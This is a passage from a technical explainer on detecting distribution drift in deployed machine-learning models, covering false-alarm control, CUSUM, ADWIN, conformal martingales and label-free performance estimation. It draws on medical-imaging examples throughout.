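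*Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (2026) describes SAIL, a method that starts a new cluster whenever an input is not near an existing one. SAIL also monitors how the clusters' relative weights change, which could reveal the hospital's shift towards chest X-rays. Starting a cluster from one input is reasonable for keeping track of the data, but a monitor should not treat later inputs as familiar just because they are near that cluster, since the first input might be a fault.

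Even a large, cohesive group may come from a fault, as with 50 blank scans from one broken machine, so someone should look at a few members before the system accepts the group. In a second version of MINAS, by de Faria and colleagues, a specialist labels the centre of each new cluster, which takes far less work than labelling every flagged input.

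## Setting alarms for monitoring that never stops

A drift monitor usually runs several tests a day for as long as the model is in use, so even a low false-alarm rate per test leads to frequent false alarms. If a monitor tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance that no test raises an alarm on a given day is $0.95^{14}$, or 49%. About 15 of every 30 days will therefore have at least one false alarm.

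### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each of the 14 tests to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which keeps the chance of a false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. This holds even if the features are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But at 5% a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is still 79%.

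The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't solve this. On a day without drift, every flag is false, so a 5% target still allows a 5% chance of a false alarm that day.

The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. The table shows how often a test on one day's patients detects the change in the earlier clinic example, where the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 14%.

| Level for each test | Corrects for | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
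|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nothing | 32% | 98% |
| 0.0036 | 14 features | 6% | 89% |
| 0.00012 | 14 features on 30 days | 1% | About 60% |

The last row limits the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5%. Keeping that limit for a year would require a level of 0.00001. Because monitoring has no end date, a correction of this kind can never cover all of it.

### False alarms in a simulated month

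In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh measured false alarms under daily monitoring. The data were about 30,000 census records with 14 features from the Adult Income dataset. Each day's inputs came from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm in the 30-day cycle was false. In a separate test with 200 inputs a day, Singh gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years over ten days. The figures are averages over five runs.

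| Detector | False-alarm days, 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 150 inputs | 200 inputs | Drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, limit 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

PSI raised a false alarm every day with batches of 50 inputs, less often with larger batches, and never with 300. If each feature had ten equally full bins, chance alone would push at least one of 14 features past 0.2 on only about 22% of days with batches of 100. Sparse bins probably caused many of the other alarms, so PSI may need quite a different number of inputs on other data.

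MMD may have failed to detect any drift because the features were on very different scales. The described preprocessing doesn't include dividing features by their standard deviations, and one column, a census weight, typically has values above 100,000. Without that scaling, a 20-year age difference would hardly affect the distance between two people.

The KS false-alarm counts look too low, which is a more serious problem. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should give about 15 false-alarm days out of 30, but the reported counts are 0.2 to 0.4. Related features and repeated values would lower the expected number, but even one test at 5% would give 1.5. The counts are also identical with and without a Bonferroni correction at every batch size. An overall false-alarm rate of 0.7% a day would produce about 0.2 false-alarm days, so the experiment may have used a corrected level in both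 versions.

The corrected level is also wrong. Singh gives it as about 0.007 for 14 features, but that is 0.05/7. At 0.007, 14 independent tests would still have a 9% chance of a false alarm each day. Singh concludes that the correction reduces false alarms but makes the tests less sensitive. This is true in general, but the paper's tables show no reduction in false alarms and give no detection rates for the corrected tests.

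### Run length and CUSUM

Sequential methods are designed for repeated testing. The average run length is one measure of their false alarms. It is the average number of tests until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent daily tests at a 5% significance level, it is 1/0.05, or 20 days.

A team can control either the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when the data haven't changed, or the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain why the team has to choose. If the average run length is finite, a false alarm is certain eventually. If the chance of ever having one is 5%, 95% of unchanged streams never trigger an alarm, so the average run length is infinite. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas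 recommend controlling the chance when false alarms are extremely damaging and the average run length when occasional ones are tolerable.

An average run length can also hide early alarms. A detector that raises its first false alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 1,999 the other half has an average run length of 1,000 days.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a sequential method from 1954. A daily test looks only at that day's window, so ten slightly high days in a row may never trigger an alarm. CUSUM adds up the small differences:

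1. Subtract the reference mean from the new value and divide by the reference standard deviation to get $y_t$.
2. Add $y_t - k$ to a running total, where $k$ is a small allowance for chance.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit $h$.

As a formula, the total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k)$$

and a second total tracks decreases in the same way. The values can be anything the monitor computes regularly, such as a feature's daily average or the daily share of flagged inputs.

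The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which the mean starts at 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and rises to about 56.5 from the eighth value onwards. The example uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Value number | Value | $y_t$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
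| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the 12th value, the fifth after the change. A rule that flags any single value more than three standard deviations from the mean raises no alarm, because no value exceeds 65.

The next table, from the same chapter, shows the average number of values until an alarm.

| Shift in standard deviations | Single-value rule | CUSUM |
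|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones, so a team can run both. The value of $k$ determines which shift CUSUM detects best. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, $k$ should be half the size of the shift the team needs to detect, measured in standard deviations. No other chart with the same average run length then detects that shift faster.

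Right after a repair, when the fault may still be there, an engineer can start the total at $h/2$ instead of zero. In the example, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 values to 6.35, while the average run length falls only from 465 to 430.

CUSUM still needs a correction for the number of features. With one value a day, an average run length of 465 means a false alarm about every 15 months for one feature, but about every 33 days across 14 independent features. By a standard approximation, raising $h$ from 5 to about 7.6 restores the average of 465 days between false alarms across all 14. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then grows from about 10 days to about 16.

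The reference mean also has to be accurate. If the estimate is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, the same approximation gives an average run length of about 140 days for one feature, instead of 465.

### ADWIN

CUSUM needs a fixed reference mean and a target shift. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how quickly the data change. It keeps a window of recent values that grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes the basic procedure:

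1. Add the new value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part in every possible way.
3. For each split, compare the averages of the two parts.
4. If they differ by more than the cut-off for any split, report a change and drop the older part.

For values between 0 and 1, *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses the cut-off

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_1}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_2}}$$

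where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two parts and $\delta$ controls false alarms. Each new value leads to many comparisons, so $\delta$ has to be tiny. The paper sets it to $1/T^3$ for a stream of $T$ values. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey, describes a related method called SEED, which uses a Bonferroni correction instead.

For a stream of 100,000 values, $\delta$ is $10^{-15}$. If the share of chest X-rays jumps from 50% to 80% after the first 10,000 values, ADWIN reports the change after about 260 new X-rays. If the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 14% at the same point, ADWIN never reports the change, because the first term alone is 0.042, which is more than the difference of 0.04. Common software versions use a larger $\delta$ and a formula that takes the values' variance into account, so they detect smaller changes.

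ADWIN compares only averages, so it misses a change that leaves the average the same. After it drops the older data, the new data become the reference, so the alarm stops even if nobody has fixed the cause, as with any rolling reference.

### Betting against "no change"

Test martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who repeatedly bets that something has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, can't borrow, and bets at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

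If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the chance were 10%, for example, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would end up with at least 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, double the starting stake of 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the monitor runs, so the number of tests doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

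*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* explains why this approach is useful when standard CUSUM's strong assumptions about the data before and after a change are unrealistic. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) and later work use conformal p-values for the bets, which need no such assumptions. In Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, each new input gets a score and a p-value that reflects its rank among all scores so far, with ties broken at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler multiplies the wealth by

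$$1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. The average of this factor is 1 when nothing has changed, so the bet is fair.

Suppose unusual inputs get small p-values and a fault makes every p-value 0.1. A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and always bets on small values multiplies it by 1.4 each time and passes 20 at the ninth input. Since the direction of a change is usually unknown, Vovk and colleagues split the wealth equally between the three choices of $\varepsilon$ and keep redistributing 1% of it to even out the shares. This delays the alarm to about the 13th input.

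The main weakness is that the wealth usually shrinks while the data distribution stays the same. The average stays at 1 only because the wealth grows enormously in a few runs. When Vovk and colleagues simulated a million inputs without a change, the median wealth at the end was $10^{-1720}$. From there, the wealth would take a very long time to reach 20 after a real change.

One remedy is to apply CUSUM to the wealth and raise an alarm when the wealth has grown by a factor of $c$ from any earlier point. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier point. Both guarantee an average run length of at least $c$ inputs before a false alarm, but they no longer limit the chance of ever raising one. Individual runs also vary widely. With $c$ at one million, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure ran for 1.125 million inputs on average before a false alarm, but a quarter of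 the runs ended before 320,000.

Vovk and colleagues tested the methods on models trained to predict the quality of white wines. After 1,000 more white wines, the stream switched to red. With the alarm set at a wealth of 100, a score based on the distance to the nearest training example raised it after a median of 29 red wines, and a score based on a random forest's prediction errors raised it after 70. The distance score needs no labels, but it would also detect a change that did the model no harm. The switch was large and came early, before the wealth had shrunk much, so detection in a long-running system could be far slower.

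Bhattacharyya and Ramdas solve the shrinking problem while still limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Their gambler splits the initial wealth among many bets that start at different times, so when a late change occurs, there is a bet that hasn't yet lost anything. Later bets get smaller shares and must grow more to trigger an alarm, but the extra delay increases only with the logarithm of the time before the change, whereas the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to that time. In a simulated shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the new method detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster. The theory assumes independent inputs.

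### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

A standard conformal martingale raises an alarm for any lasting change it can detect, including harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to avoid this by running two martingales:

1. The first uses the model's prediction errors, so it needs labels. The second uses only the inputs.
2. When the second detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate which kinds of input have become more common.
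3. WATCH gives past inputs of those kinds more weight when it calculates the first martingale's p-values.
4. If the first martingale still reaches its limit, WATCH raises an alarm.

If both martingales have detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the historical data for reweighting to work. If only the first has, concept shift is the more likely cause.

In a test on data from a medical spending survey, the mix of people changed, but the model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least as often as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 images, WATCH raised no alarm when some images became slightly brighter, but it raised one when 70% became much brighter.

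Prinster and colleagues also simulated concept shift on the survey. WATCH needed 116 inputs on average to detect it, compared with 537 for a method that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss. The standard martingale, which does not reweight, needed 115, so reweighting does not explain the advantage. The advantage nearly disappeared when both approaches controlled the average run length instead, at 102 inputs against 111.

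The limit on false alarms holds only if the estimated weights are right, so a poor estimate can also trigger an alarm. The theory also requires that each new input not depend on the order of earlier inputs, though it may depend on which inputs they were. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition. The fifth version adds it and states that the experiments are unaffected.

### Correlated inputs and overlapping windows

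Most of these guarantees fail when inputs depend on each other. Suppose a hospital's window contains 1,000 X-rays from 200 patients, with five nearly identical images of each. The window holds only as much information as 200 independent X-rays. A two-sided test that treats all 1,000 as independent has a false-alarm rate of about 38% instead of the intended 5%.

Keeping one image per patient solves this problem. To handle patterns in time, Vovk and colleagues suggest adding inputs to the test in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling a whole day's inputs removes the difference between morning and evening patients, but not between Saturday and Monday patients.

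Tests on overlapping windows are correlated even when the inputs are independent. If a monitor tests the latest 25 inputs after every new one, consecutive tests share 24 inputs. When the first test raises no alarm, the second is less likely to raise one, so keeping the first test's limit makes false alarms rarer than intended and detection slower. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, correct for this by simulation. They draw many short streams from the reference sample, set the first limit so that the intended share of streams exceeds it, and discard those streams. They then set the next limit from the remaining streams and repeat the process for later tests. Once the number of tests equals the window size, the limit stays constant.

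In their simulations, average run lengths were within about 1% of the target, while two older methods missed it by about 20% to 25% on average. On tissue scans from three hospitals, the target run length was 5,000 scans and the average was 4,949. When the scans switched to a fourth hospital, detection took 53 scans on average.

### Setting limits by replaying past logs

The simulated streams in that method consist of inputs drawn at random, so they lose any correlation between neighbouring inputs in the real stream. Replaying past logs in their original order keeps it. An engineer can set the limits as follows:

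1. Choose a long period in which the model worked well, and remove known faults.
2. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable for the whole monitor, such as one every 90 days.
3. Run the complete monitor on the logs day by day, with the same features, windows and rules for updating the reference as in live use.
4. Record the smallest p-value across all features each day. For CUSUM, record the largest running total instead.
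5. Set a single limit that gives the acceptable number of alarms, counting several alarm days in a row as one alarm.
6. Check the limit on a later period that played no part in choosing it.
7. Add artificial changes to the logs, such as a wrong unit or a new mix of patients, and measure how long the monitor takes to detect them.

Setting the limit from the most extreme result across features accounts for correlations between them. If several of the 14 features are nearly identical, the limit can be less strict than Bonferroni's, and the monitor will detect more drift. If step 7 shows that detection is too slow, the engineer can try a longer window, fewer features or a different measure before accepting more false alarms.

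A short history gives only a rough limit. Two alarms in 180 days match the target of one every 90 days, but the true average gap between alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 740 days. Joining randomly chosen weeks from the logs produces longer test streams and keeps the weekly cycle and most of the short-term correlation. These streams can't reproduce conditions missing from the logs, such as a flu season, so the engineer should repeat the replay as more history accumulates. The engineer should also repeat it whenever the data pipeline or the reference sample changes.

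## Judging whether a detected shift harms the model

A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the change affects anything the model uses or whether the model's performance has worsened. Each of those two questions needs its own evidence.

Suppose a hospital's X-ray software starts printing a small logo in one corner of every image. A test on the pixels will detect the change. The model's outputs stay the same if it ignores that corner; otherwise they change, but the predictions may become worse, better or neither. To tell which, we need the correct answers for the new images, or assumptions that substitute for them.

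### Changes that the output layer ignores

In most image classifiers, the main part of the network turns the image into an embedding, and an output layer then computes a score for each condition as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Some changes to the embedding cancel out in these sums. If a score is $a + b$, adding 3 to $a$ and subtracting 3 from $b$ changes the embedding but not the score.

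In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used this fact to create shifts that could not affect a model's predictions. They took two published chest X-ray models trained on different hospital collections. Each model represents an image as an embedding of 1,024 numbers and has 18 outputs, of which only 11 are active. That leaves 1,013 independent directions in which the embedding can move without changing any output. The team moved the embeddings of 2,000 images along one such direction, by three distances in each model.

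Two monitors then used MMD to compare altered and unaltered samples of 200 images. The monitor on the embeddings, which were reduced to 64 components, raised an alarm in all six cases. The monitor on the scores for five conditions raised none, and the outputs were identical apart from rounding errors. The embeddings had changed, so the alarms were correct, but retraining the model in response would have achieved nothing. The shifts were fairly large but within the range that the team later produced by altering the images themselves.

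In that later experiment, Badea and colleagues altered the images in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as brightness, blur, rotation and a covered centre, each at three strengths. Across the two models, the embedding monitor detected 97% of the alterations and the output monitor 52%. With unaltered images, both raised alarms in only 3% to 7% of windows.

For the median alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the embeddings was in directions that don't affect the five scores. These make up 99.5% of all directions, so the alterations affected the scores far more than random changes of the same size would have.

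Embedding monitors can miss shifts that output monitors detect. In a second experiment with two newer networks, the team moved the embeddings so that all five scores rose by a fixed amount. Of the six shifts tested, the output monitor detected the four larger ones and the embedding monitor detected none. The original models' embedding monitor also raised no alarm in any of the six cases where the team moved the embeddings in a direction outside its 64 components.

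### Which signals predicted harm

The main measure of harm was a rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 otherwise). A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 for a patient who has the condition and 0.64 for one who doesn't.

For each monitoring signal, Badea and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the rise in the Brier score, using one model and nine of the ten kinds of alteration. They then tested it on the tenth kind with the other model. The table shows the prediction error as a percentage of the error from always predicting the average harm, so a signal above 100% does worse than predicting the average. The table also covers two other kinds of harm, a fall in AUROC and a fall in the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found.

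| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUROC | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 46% | 163% | 174% |
| Change in average scores | 71% | 93% | 109% |
| MMD on probabilities | 85% | 59% | 75% |
| Change in average pixels | 100% | 92% | 93% |
| Change in average embedding | 104% | 60% | 68% |
| MMD on embeddings | 111% | 57% | 61% |

The first three signals were the only ones that significantly beat both this guess and a prediction based on the alteration's strength. But the best signal for the Brier score was the worst for AUROC and F1, where MMD on embeddings did best. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if every patient's score rises by the same amount, the average probability changes and the Brier score may worsen, but AUROC stays the same. A team therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal to predict it.

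The evidence for these rankings is limited because both models performed poorly on the test images, which came from a different source than their training data. Their AUROCs averaged 0.733 and 0.714 over the five conditions, below the 0.75 minimum the team had set in advance. The team kept the models anyway, disclosed the decision and narrowed its claims.

The result for the six harmless shifts follows from algebra and does not depend on the models' quality, but the rankings might. The two newer networks, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772, reproduced the six-to-none result. The change in average probabilities again predicted the rise in the Brier score best, with 40% of the simple guess's error. This time the two embedding signals were also more accurate than the guess, with 54% and 59% of its error, so embeddings can sometimes help to predict this kind of harm. All 30 alterations were artificial.

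When an embedding monitor raises an alarm but the model's outputs have not changed, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the scanner settings, image processing and data source. They would withdraw or recalibrate the model only with further evidence, such as a change in its outputs or in its performance on labelled cases.

### What average performance conceals

An earlier study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap between detectable change and measured performance. The data were 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier predicted 14 findings, and the researchers tested for drift by running MMD on a combination of image embeddings and the classifier's outputs.

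During the first wave of COVID-19, the drift test detected a change after a delay, while the average AUROC stayed about the same. The stable AUROC does not show that the model handled COVID-19 well, because it measured only how well the model ranked patients on the same 14 findings, which software extracted from radiologists' reports to use as labels.

The test's power depended heavily on the number of images. In one experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the live window with images of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the change once they replaced 40% of the window. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced 50%. The COVID-19 test also used samples of 500, so the shift it detected must have changed the images or outputs much more. Power also varied between age groups. With 4,000 images, the test detected a change when 5% of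 the window was replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference.

In an experiment that changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average performance measures moved by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings moved more. Averaging explains part of the difference. If the AUROC for one of 14 findings falls from 0.90 to 0.76, the average falls by only 0.01.

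A change in the mix of patients can hide a large drop in accuracy for one group. Suppose a model is right for 95% of outpatients and 80% of inpatients, and the hospital has equal numbers of each, so overall accuracy is 87.5%. The next year, 80% of patients are outpatients, and accuracy for inpatients falls to 57.5%. Overall accuracy is still 87.5% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 57.5%), so a dashboard that shows only the overall figure will not show the drop for inpatients.

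Reporting each group separately solves this, but small groups give noisy results. With 50 labelled inpatients, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 5.7 percentage points, so a five-point drop could easily be chance. Kore and colleagues note that tracking many separate measures is noisy and hard to follow. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on where errors would do the most damage, and add any group that a drift alarm points to.

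### Labelling a small sample

The most direct way to check for harm is to label some recent inputs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 X-rays in a live window come from a new scanner. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of those. It would be better to label 100 from the new scanner and 100 from the rest.

If the model gets 20% of the first group wrong and 5% of the second, the new scanner needs attention. The error rate for the whole window is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5%, or 5.75%. If the engineer averaged the two rates without weighting them by each group's share of the window, the result would be 12.5%, more than twice as high.

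The weights have to be current. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital has 90% male patients and accepts a false-alert rate of up to 10%. The model's false-alert rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, so it is 9.2% overall. If the mix reverses, the overall rate rises to 18.8%, but staff who keep checking 90 men and ten women each month will still estimate it at 9.2%. A drift test on the inputs would show that the sampling plan is out of date, so it is useful here even though the hospital has timely labels.

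Deciding when to label inputs, and which ones, can also be automated. Active testing selects the inputs likely to contribute most to the model's total loss, a measure of its errors. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates performance without labels and requests some only when the estimate becomes too uncertain. Some labels should still come from randomly chosen inputs, since labeling only where errors are expected can miss errors elsewhere.

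### Tracking errors as labels arrive

When labels arrive continuously, an engineer can test performance itself instead of the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones by how much they increase the model's risk, which is its average loss. If each error costs 1 and each correct answer 0, the risk is the error rate. Their method has four steps:

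1. Use labelled historical data to calculate an upper limit for the normal risk.
2. Add a tolerance for how much worse the model may become.
3. As labels arrive, update a lower limit for the average risk since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit for the live risk exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

Suppose 1,000 historical cases give an error rate of 10% and an upper limit of 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm line is 17.5%. A live error rate of 20% does not trigger an alarm while its lower limit is 16%, but it does once more labels raise that limit above 17.5%.

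The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can check it after every label. If the increase in risk never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also covers concept shift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits altered in several ways, tolerating an increase of up to ten percentage points in the error rate. Moving the digits within the image was the only alteration that consistently triggered the alarm, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In another test, they added three levels of fog to small photographs, and the model gave a set of possible answers for each photograph. Only the thickest fog consistently made these sets miss the correct answer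 too often.

The method averages the risk over the whole monitoring period, so a long period of low risk delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 25%. The average takes another 500 cases to reach 15%, even without any allowance for chance. After 10,000 cases at 10%, it takes another 5,000. Starting a new test at regular intervals avoids this delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a test at every time point, but it controls the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

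Delayed labels postpone the alarm, but the method still works if the labelled cases are representative. They may not be if some labels arrive sooner than others. If customers report fraud within days but the bank waits months before it counts a payment as legitimate, nearly all the first labelled payments will be fraudulent. The bank should wait until all payments from a given week have had the same amount of time to be reported.

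A second model can make a few labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use it to label the remaining inputs, then correct for its mistakes:

$$\hat{R} = \tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(R_{\text{labelled}} - \tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the error rate according to the second model's labels, and $R$ is the error rate according to the true labels. Suppose $\tilde{R}$ is 12% on 1,500 unlabelled inputs and 13% on 100 labelled inputs, while $R$ on those 100 is 18%. The estimate is 12% + (18% − 13%), or 17%. It is correct on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model makes it less precise.

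Adding unlabelled images sped up detection only modestly in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Noise gradually increased the model's errors until the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Using one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, the method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when it used only the true labels. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay detection.

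### Learning to predict errors

If no labels arrive in time, another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the previous method in this way:

1. Use labelled historical data to train an error estimator, which predicts the size of the model's error from the input alone.
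2. On other labelled historical data, choose a cut-off for what counts as a large error and a cut-off on the estimator's prediction for flagging an input.
3. Choose both so that the flags catch as many large errors as possible while at most 20% of flags are false.
4. In live use, raise an alarm if the share of flagged inputs rises by more than chance and the chosen tolerance allow.

The estimator only needs to separate large errors from small ones, not predict their exact size. This can be easier than the model's original task. One image classifier, for example, made many of its mistakes on men with blond hair, so an estimator could do well by recognising that group.

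Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. It detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is not quite fair, because each version used a different definition of harm, and 2,971 of the shifts were harmful under one definition but 1,218 under the other.

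Natural shifts were harder to detect. The team trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected only 1%. The team counted any increase in error as harmful, so some missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

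The limit on false alarms assumes that the share of inputs falsely flagged does not rise after deployment. Suppose 10% of historical inputs were flagged, with 8% of all inputs flagged and having large errors and 2% flagged without them. If 20% of live inputs are flagged, the method assumes that at most 2% are false flags, so at least 18% have large errors. However, the new flags may come from inputs that look difficult but that the model handles well. If false flags have risen from 2% to 12%, the share of inputs flagged with large errors is still 8% and the alarm is false, which can only be detected with labels.

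A weak error estimator can also make the method useless. Badea and colleagues tried a version of it on their X-ray models, but their estimators explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error, and the resulting signals predicted the rise in the Brier score no better than the simple guess. They do not consider this a fair test of the original method, and they recommend setting a minimum quality for the estimator before relying on it.

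### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The model's confidence can also be used to estimate its accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that, for example, 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its expected accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and a model calibrated on historical data can lose its calibration when the data change.

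In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a simple alternative, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of labelled historical images, and its confidence is above 0.75 on 90% of all the labelled images. The engineer uses 0.75 as the threshold, and if 82% of live images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Another method, difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the historical accuracy.

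Accuracy can be a poor measure when one class is rare. If lesions fill 1% of a brain scan, a model that misses all of them is still 99% accurate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore calibrate confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate measures such as the share of lesions found. Across 6,572 test settings, they report estimation errors 43% lower than those of earlier methods on real-world classification tasks and over 50% lower on outlining objects in images.

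*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence-based methods on chest X-rays from three collections. The accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on average for images from the same collection as the training data, but by about five points for images from the other collections. An error that large would make the estimates of little use to a hospital that wants to detect a five-point drop in accuracy.

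They also trained a model on images in which two white bars usually appeared with the disease and rarely without it. When they broke this pattern in the test images, the model's accuracy fell. The estimates of its accuracy fell too, but not far enough, because the model was still too confident in predictions based on the bars. All the methods performed poorly when the disease became much more or less common.

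### Why the estimates need assumptions

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier from unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift, because the same inputs can be consistent with different labels. In the pneumonia example from the first section, the share of patients who cough rose from 10.1% to 13.5%. The rise could be due to label shift, with pneumonia going from 0.1% to 5% of patients, or to covariate shift, with a harmless cold making more people cough. A model that never predicts pneumonia would be 95% accurate in the first case and about 99.9% accurate in the second.

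Most methods assume covariate shift. One is importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as giving more weight to labelled historical cases of kinds that have become more common. In the earlier example with 80% outpatients, it estimates an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. The true figure was 87.5%, because accuracy for inpatients had also fallen and the estimate assumes that only the mix of patients changed. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) also limits its method to covariate shift.

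Concept shift breaks this assumption. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 patients for sepsis. It predicts sepsis for 200 with 90% confidence and no sepsis for 800 with 95% confidence. The model is well calibrated, so its predictions are correct for 180 patients in the first group and 760 in the second, an accuracy of 94%.

The hospital then adopts a stricter definition of sepsis, and half of the 180 patients don't meet it. The patients and their charts haven't changed, so the model makes the same predictions with the same confidence.

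| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of sepsis | 180 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Correct predictions of no sepsis | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| True accuracy | 94% | 85% |
| Estimate from average confidence | 94% | 94% |

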